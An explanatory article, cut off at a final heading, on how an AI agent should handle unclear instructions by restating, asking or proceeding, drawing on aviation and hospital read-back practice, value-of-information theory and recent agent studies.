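# Read-back and clarifying questions: when an AI agent should restate a task, ask about it or go ahead

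## Three ways to handle an unclear instruction

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools. It can search files, run commands, send messages and change records, often over dozens of steps with nobody watching. People direct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. An agent given an unclear instruction can restate the task and wait for the user to check it, ask the user a question, or go ahead on its best reading. Soldiers, pilots and hospital staff faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Their main remedy is read-back, in which the receiver repeats the instruction, or their understanding of it, so that the sender can correct it before anyone acts.

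A manager might tell an agent to "clean up the old customer records before Friday's audit". A colleague who attended that morning's meeting might know what to do, but the agent does not. "Clean up" may mean delete, archive, or correct misspelt names and duplicates. The manager gave no cutoff date for "old" and did not say which records to clean up, though the company may keep them in a sales database, a billing system and a folder of spreadsheets. The agent also cannot tell from the audit whether to delete anything. If the auditors want proof that the company keeps its records for the legal period, deletion would destroy the evidence, but if they are checking that it does not hold personal data for too long, deletion may be what the manager wants.

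### What an instruction can leave out

An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions, as "clean up" does here. An underspecified instruction lacks a fact that the agent needs to do the task as the user wants, such as the name of the database. In *LHAW*, a test of agents on long office and programming tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds by whether the agent could finish the task. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different answer that may be complete, while nobody can solve an underspecified one without the missing information.

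In practice the distinction isn't always clear. An agent that picks its own cut-off date for "old" will also finish the job, and may even be right. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses "underspecified" more broadly, for any request whose wording and available context together don't settle what the agent should do. Including context is useful because the manager's sentence would be clear enough in a company with one customer database and a written rule that staff archive records after five years without a purchase. An agent that can look up such a rule should do so before asking anyone.

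People often leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, so the gaps in their instructions are not random. A manager who has spent all week in the billing system, for example, will not think to name it.

Pu and colleagues sorted missing information into four kinds after studying how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company.

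| Kind | What the agent does not know | In the customer-records instruction | An example from Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Delete, archive or correct? | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | The limits and rules for the work | How old is "old"? Are any records exempt? | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
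| Input | Which data, file or system to use | Which database? | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | The background needed to read the request correctly | What will the auditors look for? | "Send the report to the team", with several teams |

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats inputs as part of context and makes two versions of each gap, one ambiguous and one with the information missing altogether. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. In the other, the user names the file but doesn't say what to do with it.

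Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out, at least for the one model on which they compared the two. A phrase like "the file" often led the model to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas it could notice when the detail was missing entirely. The manager's "old" is vague in the same way, because it sounds like a criterion but doesn't specify one.

### Restating, asking and going ahead

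An agent that restates the task might write that it will move every record in the billing database with no purchase since January 2021 to the archive and delete nothing, then wait for the manager to confirm. This is a good read-back because she can disagree with any part of it. A bad read-back would repeat her own words, asking whether the agent should clean up the old customer records before Friday's audit. She would say yes, but neither of them would know whether they meant the same thing.

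Read-back needs some adapting for AI agents. In an example from *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a nurse takes a telephone order for amoxicillin and reads back "875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days". Repeating the order word for word is useful because the nurse may have misheard a number. A typed instruction reaches the agent intact, but the agent may misinterpret it, so it has to restate its interpretation.

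Even on the radio, repeating an instruction correctly does not show that the listener understood it. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, studied 386 reports that pilots and controllers had filed with a US aviation safety database. In one, a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot replied "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The number was correct, and the controller took the reply as a change of heading. The pilot meant altitude, descended, and lost the required distance from other traffic.

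A clarifying question asks the user for a fact or preference that the instruction left out or left open. The agent can ask an open question ("What do you mean by old?") or offer a choice ("Archive or delete?"). A choice is quicker to answer, but it limits the manager to readings the agent has already thought of, which here don't include "correct the duplicates."

The agent can also just start, either silently or with a stated assumption, which is a note telling the user how it has read the task. A stated assumption can have the same wording as a read-back, but the agent goes ahead without waiting for a reply. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. For agents, the company leans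 towards going ahead. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model is supposed to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world.

Combining these approaches is probably sensible. The agent could list candidate records, which changes nothing, and stop for an answer only before moving or deleting them. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend software that lets agents raise a specific open point before taking any action that depends on it.

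### Closing the loop

Read-back is the second of three steps in closed-loop communication, as described by StatPearls, an online medical reference. First, the sender addresses the message to a particular receiver, by name where possible. The receiver then acknowledges it aloud and asks for clarification if necessary. Finally, the sender checks that the receiver has understood correctly.

The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024), a handbook for a widely taught course in medical teamwork, gives an example. Dr Smith asks Barb to give the patient 1 mg of epinephrine by intravenous push. Barb repeats the drug, dose and route, Dr Smith confirms them, and Barb later reports that the patient has received the drug. Using Barb's name makes clear who should give the drug, and the repetition shows Dr Smith what Barb heard. Dr Smith listens to the repetition and catches any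 mistake in it. This step is called the hear-back, and the repetition is useless without it. Barb's final report is a fourth step, which many descriptions leave out.

Acknowledging an instruction is no substitute for repeating it. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* (Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) compares the loop to a messaging app that marks a message as sent, received and seen, where only a reply shows the sender that the other person has understood. By that standard, an agent that answers "Understood, I'll take care of it" has shown the manager only that it has seen the instruction.

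People who use the term "closed-loop communication" do not always know what it covers. In *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025) surveyed staff at a British veterinary hospital before a training exercise. Of the 33 who answered, 30 said they understood the term, but only four could describe its three stages. Most took it to mean clear communication in general. The survey was small and covered one hospital, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of any person or agent who merely promises to "confirm understanding".

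StatPearls traces closed-loop communication to military radio. In aviation it became a formal duty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, defines read-back as repeating a message, or the appropriate part of it, to confirm correct reception. Brazil's ANAC reproduces this definition in its entry for *readback*. According to ICAO's summary of the current rules, *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), flight crews must read back the safety-related parts of a clearance, and controllers must listen for discrepancies and correct them.

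Emergency medicine borrowed from both the military and the airlines. *Flexible knowledge repertoires* (Jacobsson, Hargestam and colleagues, 2012) describes emergency teams adapting military communication methods, and hospitals adopted the airlines' team training, known as crew resource management. AHRQ and the US Department of Defense then wrote team guidelines for health care that strongly emphasize the closed loop. StatPearls acknowledges that there is little empirical proof that the closed loop is useful in health care. Hospital rules and trials need to be examined separately.

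Hospitals also build read-back into the handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility for unfinished work from one person or agent to another. AHRQ's definition of a handoff includes a chance to ask questions, clarify and confirm. I-PASS, a handoff format that doctors mention in *Qualitative Study on Safe and Effective Handover Information*, ends with "synthesis by receiver", in which the person taking over sums up what they have heard. The manager's message to the agent is a small handoff. If that agent passes the half-finished job to a second agent, that is another handoff, which the manager may not see.

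### What each response can catch

A read-back catches a misreading that the sender would recognise as wrong, so it suits the kinds of things people actually leave out. The manager never thought to mention the billing system, but if the agent proposes to archive records in the sales database, she will object at once.

A restatement catches a misunderstanding only if the manager is paying attention. Cardosi and colleagues cite recordings of real air traffic in which controllers, who are trained and have a duty to listen, corrected an average of 66% of wrong read-backs, ranging from 89% for aircraft en route to 50% on the ground frequency. They suggest that controllers miss errors because more than 99% of read-backs are correct, so they hear what they expect to hear. A manager who has approved forty accurate restatements in a row is in much the same position.

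The sender can also be wrong. Cardosi and colleagues found 73 reports of what they call "Hearback Type II" errors, in which the controller misses their own mistake. These made up 18% of the communication errors in the sample. People file such reports voluntarily, mostly after something has gone wrong, so the share is a poor guide to how common these errors are in ordinary flying. Typically, the pilot correctly repeats an instruction that the controller never meant to give. The controller could notice that the read-back differs from what they intended, but this check can't catch a mistake in the intention itself. If a manager mistakenly believes that the auditors want old records deleted, she will approve the deletion even when the agent restates it perfectly.

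An open question might work better in that case. If the agent asks what the auditors will be checking, the manager may go and find out. But the agent can ask only if it notices that something is missing, and some gaps are invisible. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, the request is to find all users, which is also a valid task. They filter such cases out of their test, which is fair to the agents, but real requests will have the same problem. If the manager forgets to say that the company must keep the records of customers who are suing it, her request will still look complete.

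Early evidence suggests that agents notice some gaps much more readily than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on unclear clean-up and maintenance instructions. The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but they didn't ask steadily more as the intent became vaguer, and higher stakes made little difference. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent unsure of the target can ask which of several candidates is meant, but has nothing definite to ask about when the purpose is vague. If that is right, the agent would ask the manager which database she means but might never ask what "clean up" is for.

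If the agent goes ahead, it won't catch a misunderstanding before it acts. Going ahead is safe only if somebody will notice a mistake and can undo it, and one condition can hold without the other. Records archived by mistake are easy to restore, but the mistake is easy to miss. Records deleted without a backup can't be recovered, however quickly the manager notices. If the agent wrongly merges two customers' records, the mistake may go unnoticed for a year, until nobody can tell which orders belonged to whom. Stating an assumption makes a mistake easier to notice, if the manager reads it, but no easier to undo.

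A wrong guess can do more harm when it comes from an agent than from a chatbot that only answers. If a chatbot misreads a question about old customer records, the user gets an unhelpful paragraph, sees what went wrong and rephrases, so the answer serves as a read-back. Ji and colleagues point out that a wrong guess in question answering produces an incorrect answer, while an agent acting on the same guess can delete the wrong branch of a code repository or restart the wrong service. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. OpenAI advises working out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and asking as appropriate.

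Asking is also more disruptive for an agent's user than for a chatbot's. A chatbot's user is already in the conversation, while an agent's user has usually gone off to do something else. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of calling the user back: it interrupts them, the work stops while the agent waits, and they trust the agent less if it asks too much. An agent that checked every doubtful record with the manager would be safe, but she would probably have done the job faster herself. Whether a question is worth the disruption depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

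## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists judge a question by the value of information, which is how much learning the answer before acting would improve the expected result, not counting the time, effort or money spent learning it. An agent should ask when this value outweighs the burden of the interruption. Over-asking means asking when it doesn't, and under-asking means failing to ask when it does.

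### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard worked out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. A higher bid would earn more if it won, but is less likely to win. To learn the lowest rival bid before choosing its own, the company should pay up to the amount by which knowing it would raise expected profit. A fact that would not change its bid is worth nothing to the company.

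Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language-model agents. Their agent holds a set of beliefs b, which gives a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected result of the best action the agent can take on those beliefs. A question q has several possible answers y, and each answer would change the beliefs to some new set b′. The value of asking is then

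VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b′) − V(b)

or the average result after hearing the answer, minus the result of acting now. The agent subtracts a fixed cost for each question, asks the one with the highest remainder, and carries on until no question is worth its cost.

The last term is easy to get wrong because the best action doesn't always match the most likely reading. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants it to delete the old customer records and a 20% chance that she wants it to archive them. Rebuilding wrongly deleted records would take 600 minutes, while deleting wrongly archived ones later would take 10. The expected loss is 120 minutes for deleting and 8 for archiving, so an agent that can't ask should archive. An answer would save only those 8 minutes on average. If getting it would take more of the manager's time than that, the agent should archive the records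 and tell her.

The value of a question also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Suppose the agent is torn between two names for the archive folder, and a wrong choice takes a minute to fix. It is also 95% sure which of two databases the user means, but a wrong choice there takes 600 minutes to fix. Asking about the folder would remove more uncertainty (1 bit against about 0.3), but it would save only half a minute on average, while asking about the database would save 30. For this reason, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise the common practice of choosing questions by information gain. Uncertainty is still a useful clue when all mistakes are about equally serious. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimated how widely a user's possible intentions were spread,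 and this worked better than existing uncertainty measures for identifying cases where a question would improve the result. They add that the decision to ask should depend on whether speed or care matters more to the user.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on tasks with mixed stakes. In one game, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. Across all their tasks and question costs, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level, but the right level changes with the stakes, so somebody has to retune it for every task. Ask2Decide, a test described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), builds the value of information into its scoring. It uses problems that a solver can optimise, so the solver can compute how much worse a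 plan may turn out if a fact stays hidden. The test also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, and a good agent shouldn't ask about them.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in a calendar entry.

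Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Without the option of asking, LookOut should act if p is above a threshold p\*, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected utility:

p\* = harm of unwanted action ÷ (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

Asking adds a third line to the graph and splits this threshold in two. A question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but slower than a wanted one, so asking tends to be best when p, the probability that the user wants an appointment, is in the middle of its range. For example, say that acting scores 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.4 and 0.8 in those two cases, and asking scores 0.9 and 0.6. LookOut should then do nothing if p is below 0.29, ask if it is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act if it is higher.

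The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted window is worse for someone deep in other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. Someone in a hurry loses more if LookOut does nothing, so the threshold for acting should be lower. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. When LookOut had less information, it could do less of the task. For example, if it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

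An agent that already has an instruction can rarely do nothing, but it can restate the task. Horvitz's model covers a single decision, while an agent's work involves a long series of them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore models how to space confirmations over a task with many steps.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent plans to archive every record in the billing database with no purchase in five years. The following numbers are invented. The agent's reading is wrong with probability 0.2, and acting on a wrong reading wastes L minutes. Asking a question takes a minute and always corrects a wrong reading. Restating the task takes 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, and the manager catches a wrong restatement 60% of the time, so the chance of a mistake after restating is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

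| Option | Expected cost in minutes | If L = 1 | If L = 6 | If L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.2L | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Restate | 0.2 + 0.08L | 0.28 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going ahead takes as long on average as restating when 0.2L = 0.2 + 0.08L, or L ≈ 1.7 minutes. Restating takes as long on average as asking when L = 10. So the agent should go ahead if a mistake would waste less than about 1.7 minutes, restate if it would waste between 1.7 and 10 minutes, and ask if it would waste more. If the agent were wrong only 2% of the time, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

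Restating is useful only if the manager reads the restatement. If she catches just 20% of wrong ones, restating costs 0.2 + 0.16L and all three options tie at L = 5, so restating is never better than both alternatives. More generally, restating can be the best option only if the share of mistakes she catches is larger than the cost of a restatement divided by the cost of a question, which is 0.2 here. This threshold doesn't depend on how often the agent is wrong. Even trained air traffic controllers miss about a third of wrong read-backs, and a manager who approves everything without reading it could easily be below 20%.

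The result depends heavily on the assumption that a restatement costs a fifth as much as a question. This may be true just after the manager has sent the instruction, while she is still looking at the screen. An hour later she is busy with something else, and either message would interrupt her. If the interruption alone costs 4 minutes, a restatement costs 4.2 minutes and a question costs 5, so she would have to catch more than 84% of wrong restatements to make restating worthwhile. At 60%, the agent should go ahead if a mistake costs less than 25 minutes and ask if it costs more. Restating therefore makes most sense at the start of a task, before she has gone. (Waiting also means that the agent may do more work on a wrong reading.)

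A question can also fail, because the manager may misunderstand it or the agent may misunderstand her reply. If one question in ten fails, asking takes 1 + 0.02L minutes on average, including time lost to mistakes. If the agent also restates its new understanding after she answers, and she still catches 60% of mistakes, the average is 1.2 + 0.008L minutes. Doing both is then better than asking alone when a mistake wastes more than about 17 minutes.

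### Mistakes that nobody can undo

For records deleted without a backup, L is the value of the lost records to the company. Even if that is only a working week, or 2,400 minutes, going ahead has an expected loss of 480 minutes, compared with about 192 for restating and still 1 for asking. The agent should ask unless it misreads fewer than about one in 1,200 requests, and any agent would find it hard to know that its error rate is that low.

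Averages may also be the wrong measure for a loss like this. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that analysts usually measure the value of information by its expected monetary benefit if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk, and otherwise by the gain in expected utility or the most she should pay for the information. A manager might prefer to spend five minutes answering a question than to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a week's work, though the average loss from that risk is only 2.4 minutes. That preference isn't irrational, and people buy insurance for the same reason.

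When the user can easily correct a mistake, the agent has less reason to ask, because acting can also produce the missing information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this into REVOIR, a procedure in which a language model imagines what the user might want, simulates the user's replies, and compares the value of asking with the value of acting now. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, in one setting where the assistant's answer ended the conversation and another where the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, when corrections were possible, while all the other methods needed more.

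In these experiments, another language model played the user. It had the user's goal and could check the answer against it immediately, whereas the manager might not open the archive for a year.

### How people do it without calculating

People constantly decide whether to check what somebody meant without multiplying probabilities. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. Understanding is never perfect, so speaker and listener try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A nod may be enough for gossip but not for a telephone number, which callers to British directory enquiries repeated more than 70% of the time. The purpose has much the same role as L in the example, since people check more carefully when a mistake would matter.

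According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just assume it until something goes wrong. Three common kinds are acknowledgments such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a relevant next turn. If Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car and she says no, her answer also shows that she understood the question. Because an ordinary reply can show understanding, conversation doesn't get stuck in an endless series of confirmations.

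An agent working alone gives very little of this evidence. The manager can't see it look puzzled, and the next relevant thing it does may be the deletion. If the agent restates the task first, she gets the evidence while it is still useful.

People in a conversation also try to minimise their combined effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed this in *Referring as a collaborative process*, a study of how pairs of people agree on what they are referring to. Speakers often say something imperfect and let the listener help to fix it, because a perfect sentence would take more effort overall. The manager may be doing the same. Spelling out the database, the cutoff date and every exemption might take her five minutes, mostly on points the agent would have got right anyway, whereas a question would take one minute. So a vague instruction can be sensible if she expects the agent to ask about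 the parts that matter. If the agent never asks, she has to write out everything in advance.

The effort of checking understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can check a phrase by repeating it with a rising tone. Starting an exchange by email takes more effort, though the writer can revise the message and the reader can reread it. Clark and Brennan predict that people will use whatever method takes the least combined effort in the medium they have. For an agent writing to a busy manager, that probably means raising three open points in one message instead of three.

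Grounding theory doesn't specify how much evidence of understanding is enough, and the two sides may disagree about it. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching a game to his five-year-old son, who thinks he has understood it long before his father thinks so. The manager and the agent could be in the same position, except that the agent can act on its understanding before she can test it.

### Guessing what most people want

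Instead of asking, an agent can guess that this manager wants what most managers want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a model to compare asking with guessing. A user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. Preferences start as all "no" in one group and all "yes" in the other, and then each flips with probability p, so people in a group are similar but not identical. The assistant knows the groups' sizes and p, but not the user's group. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's score is n, minus one point for each question and each wrong guess.

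The assistant gets the highest average score by using the answers to infer the user's likely group and then guessing what that group usually wants. Suppose the groups are equal in size and n is 10. With no questions, half the guesses are wrong and the average score is 5. If p is 0.1, asking one question raises the average to about 7.4, because the answer helps a lot in predicting the other nine preferences. If p is 0.4, the answer helps little with that, and asking lowers the average to about 4.7. For n = 10, one question is better than none as long as p is below a third.

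When one group is larger, maximising the average score can be unfair to the smaller group. Suppose there are six preferences, no flips, and a 90% majority. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses what the majority wants, majority users score 6 and minority users score 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, it learns the user's group and everyone scores 5. The question raises each minority user's score by 5 and lowers each majority user's score by only 1, but it also lowers the average. An assistant that maximises the average will therefore never ask, and it will get every preference wrong for every minority user.

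The worked example has this serious problem too. An agent that is wrong with probability 0.2 may be wrong one time in five for every manager, or it may be right for four managers and always wrong for the fifth, whose industry has unusual rules about keeping records. The expected cost is the same in both cases. In the second, the fifth manager would want the agent to ask much more often, but it can't identify her unless it remembers her or knows her industry.

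Park and colleagues also consider a designer who cares about inequality. They raise each user's score to the power 1 − γ before averaging, so a higher γ gives more weight to users who do badly. In the six-preference example, γ = 0.5 is enough to make the question worthwhile. But more concern for equality doesn't always mean more questions. In the model with flips, some user may do as badly as possible whatever the assistant asks, and if γ is high enough, the best number of questions falls back to zero.

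They then tried the idea on the real preferences of 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Each person counted as liking their top two, and each question deducted 0.3 of the score for a correct guess. Four questions gave the highest average score. With γ = 5 the best number was nine, and with γ = 10 it was all ten. So for the same people, the best number can more than double if the designer cares about unusual users. The researchers chose the deduction and the values of γ, so these results don't establish how many questions a real assistant should ask.

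### Where the theory is weak

The agent needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.05 when it is really 0.2. If a mistake would waste 30 minutes, the agent will restate the task when it should have asked about it, and will lose 2.6 minutes on average instead of 1, which is tolerable. But if it puts the same probability at 0.0001 and a mistake would waste 2,400 minutes, it will go ahead and lose 480 minutes on average. Overconfidence does the most damage when a mistake would waste the most time, which is also when the rule is supposed to be most useful.

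Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that trustworthy probabilities may not be available. Typos and length can affect the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, so they instead ask the model to score how well each reading fits the conversation. These rough estimates can still be good enough. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were again language models, and the researchers say that tests with real people should come next.

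Leaving the decision to the model's own judgement did not work as well. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let reasoning models use more effort, the models generally asked fewer questions. They seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answers to what they assumed the user meant.

A harder problem is that the right reading may not have occurred to the agent. REVOIR considered five possible readings of each factual question at a time. If all five readings an agent came up with were ways to archive the customer records, it would wrongly conclude that asking whether to archive them was pointless if the manager actually wanted it to merge the duplicates. A commenter on *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world" in which the model is complete. Dong and colleagues' agent asks only closed questions to keep the calculation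 manageable, which is a related weakness.

The agent could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", though it would have to guess how much. If a mistake wastes an hour, even 5% adds an expected loss of 3 minutes. This is a good argument for open questions and restatements, because the manager can reply to either with something that wasn't on the agent's list.

In the standard theory, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that when probabilities are not well specified, the value of free information may be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to that kind of uncertainty.

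Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. also look only one question ahead to keep the calculation manageable. This can fail, as in the sushi data, where one or two questions weren't worth their cost and the average score rose above its starting point only at the third. An agent that judged each question separately would have asked none.

Nobody knows exactly how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, Park and colleagues apply the same penalty for every user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages that exceed a word limit. The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In the worked example, if a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time while a restatement still takes 12 seconds, the agent should restate until a mistake would waste an hour, instead of 10 minutes.

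In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) assign separate costs to notifying the person, the time taken to answer, and each period in which the task remains unfinished. In their model, several agents share one person who answers at most one question at a time, so the cost of a question also includes any delay it causes elsewhere. They prove that no rule that considers each agent's task separately can be optimal. An agent with other work to do may also be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

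Their agents can look for the answer before or while they wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company's retention rule is in its files, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has about a 17% chance, and after two, about 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the rule isn't there at all. As the odds fall, the agent should at some point stop looking and ask.

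Wang and colleagues compared their method with three standard rules for when to ask, using 864 artificial cases. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of the standard rules. In their model, the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, and the person always answers correctly.

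## Hospital counts and handoff trials

Hospital laboratories have measured how often a receiver gets a message wrong and how long it takes to repeat one, two numbers that the worked example had to invent. When a test gives a critical result, meaning one that may threaten the patient's life, such as a very high potassium level, the laboratory telephones the ward. Whoever answers may mishear the figure or write it down for the wrong patient.

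### Six minutes for each error caught

In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratories at three health care organisations asked the people they called to repeat the message. The repetitions exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), which the callers could then correct. Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call.

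The repetitions took about 10,500 seconds in total, or just under three hours. They caught 29 errors, which works out to about six minutes per error. Two people are on the line, so each error caught takes about twelve minutes of working time. That time is well spent if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment.

The time it takes to catch a mistake by repeating messages depends heavily on how often receivers get them wrong. If each repetition took 12.8 seconds and exposed every mistake, catching one would take about a minute of repetition when receivers got one call in five wrong, like the agent in the worked example, and more than three and a half hours when they got one in a thousand wrong.

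Physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls, or 6.3% (the published abstract gives 5%). Everyone else made 23 errors in 727 calls, or 3.2%. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to excuse senior people from repeating what they hear.

Barenfanger and colleagues counted intercepted errors but did not measure harm to patients. Some of the 29 errors might have harmed nobody, because a nurse would have questioned an absurd value or a doctor would have looked up the result before acting. But the count leaves out wrong repetitions that the caller didn't notice. If callers missed a third of all wrong repetitions, as air traffic controllers do, there were about 44 errors in total. The callers probably missed fewer, since they could compare what they heard with a written result.

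### The rule, and whether staff follow it

The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits US hospitals, included read-back in its safety goals for 2004. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes how two hospital systems put it into practice. At Baystate Health System in Massachusetts, the person taking the call gave a name or ID number, then read back the patient's name, the test, the value and the units. The technician noted the read-back in the patient's record. Baystate was also looking into software that would not release a result without this note, though a technician could still enter the note without hearing a read-back.

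Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission told hospital staff to write down and read back any verbal order or critical test result before acting on it. Its *Prepublication Standards* (2025) lists this rule as deleted from 1 January 2026. The reason given is a standard label used both for rules replaced by more direct ones and for rules moved into the inspectors' guide. The deletion was part of a much larger rewrite that cut 48% of the detailed requirements the Joint Commission had used to check hospitals against federal conditions (Joint Commission, 2025).

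*Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission webinar on the new manual, lists three requirements for verbal orders in 2026. Hospitals must keep verbal medication orders to a minimum, let only authorised staff accept and record verbal orders, and have the responsible practitioner date, time and authenticate every order. None mentions read-back. The presenters also say that expectations for compliance have not changed, and that the inspectors' guide now holds the details of some former rules. So read-back has lost its own numbered rule for hospitals, but this doesn't mean the Joint Commission now considers it useless.

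The Joint Commission's new *National Performance Goals* (2025) require hospitals to set out in writing who reports critical results, to whom and how quickly. Hospitals' handoff process must also give the person handing over and the person taking over an opportunity for discussion, though the discussion doesn't have to include a read-back.

When laboratories get through, they nearly always get a read-back. Valenstein, Wagar and colleagues studied 121 institutions for the College of American Pathologists in *Notification of critical results* (2008). According to CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008), they examined 3,545 reports of critical results, and 96% of the notification calls included a read-back. If the other 4% had the error rate that Barenfanger and colleagues found, skipped read-backs would let through only one or two errors per thousand calls. However, laboratories that join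 such a study may be more careful than average.

Reaching the right clinician is harder than getting a read-back once they answer. *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, by Harris, Leech and colleagues, found that in 49.5% of 301 cases the appropriate clinician had not read back a critical result within five minutes. The hospital then changed whom it called first, from the physician who had admitted the patient to the one who had most recently written a note about them. The failure rate fell to 31.3% of 201 cases, although the rate of failure to read back within 30 minutes did not change significantly. These figures are compatible with the 96%, which covers only calls that took place. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes incident reports in which some recipients failed to read back a result. But when clinicians had to discover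 a critical result for themselves, the laboratory had usually not reported it at all, a failure that read-back cannot prevent.

### What I-PASS asks for

A telephoned result is a single fact, but a doctor ending a shift has to pass on a whole ward of patients, each with a history, unfinished tasks and things that might go wrong overnight. I-PASS divides this handoff into five parts. The table follows the checklist used in *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* (Osman, Hamed and colleagues, 2025) and adds invented equivalents for the customer-records task.

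| Element | What it covers in a hospital | What it might be for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "We can't restore deleted records." |
| Patient summary | What led to admission, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | "The auditors want proof that we keep records for the legal period." |
| Action list | What to do, by when, and who will do it | "Archive anyone with no purchase in five years, by Thursday." |
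| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on, and what to do if a foreseeable problem arises | "If a customer is suing us, leave the record alone." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks | The agent says what it will do and asks about anything unclear. |

The sender is responsible for the first four elements, and the receiver for the last, synthesis. Synthesis differs from reading back a laboratory value because a doctor who has just heard three minutes about a patient can't repeat it all and has to choose what matters. If they leave out the one thing the outgoing doctor was worried about, the omission shows that they haven't understood, even if everything they said was correct. This makes synthesis a closer model for an AI agent than word-for-word repetition, and it also combines restating with asking.

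### The nine-hospital study

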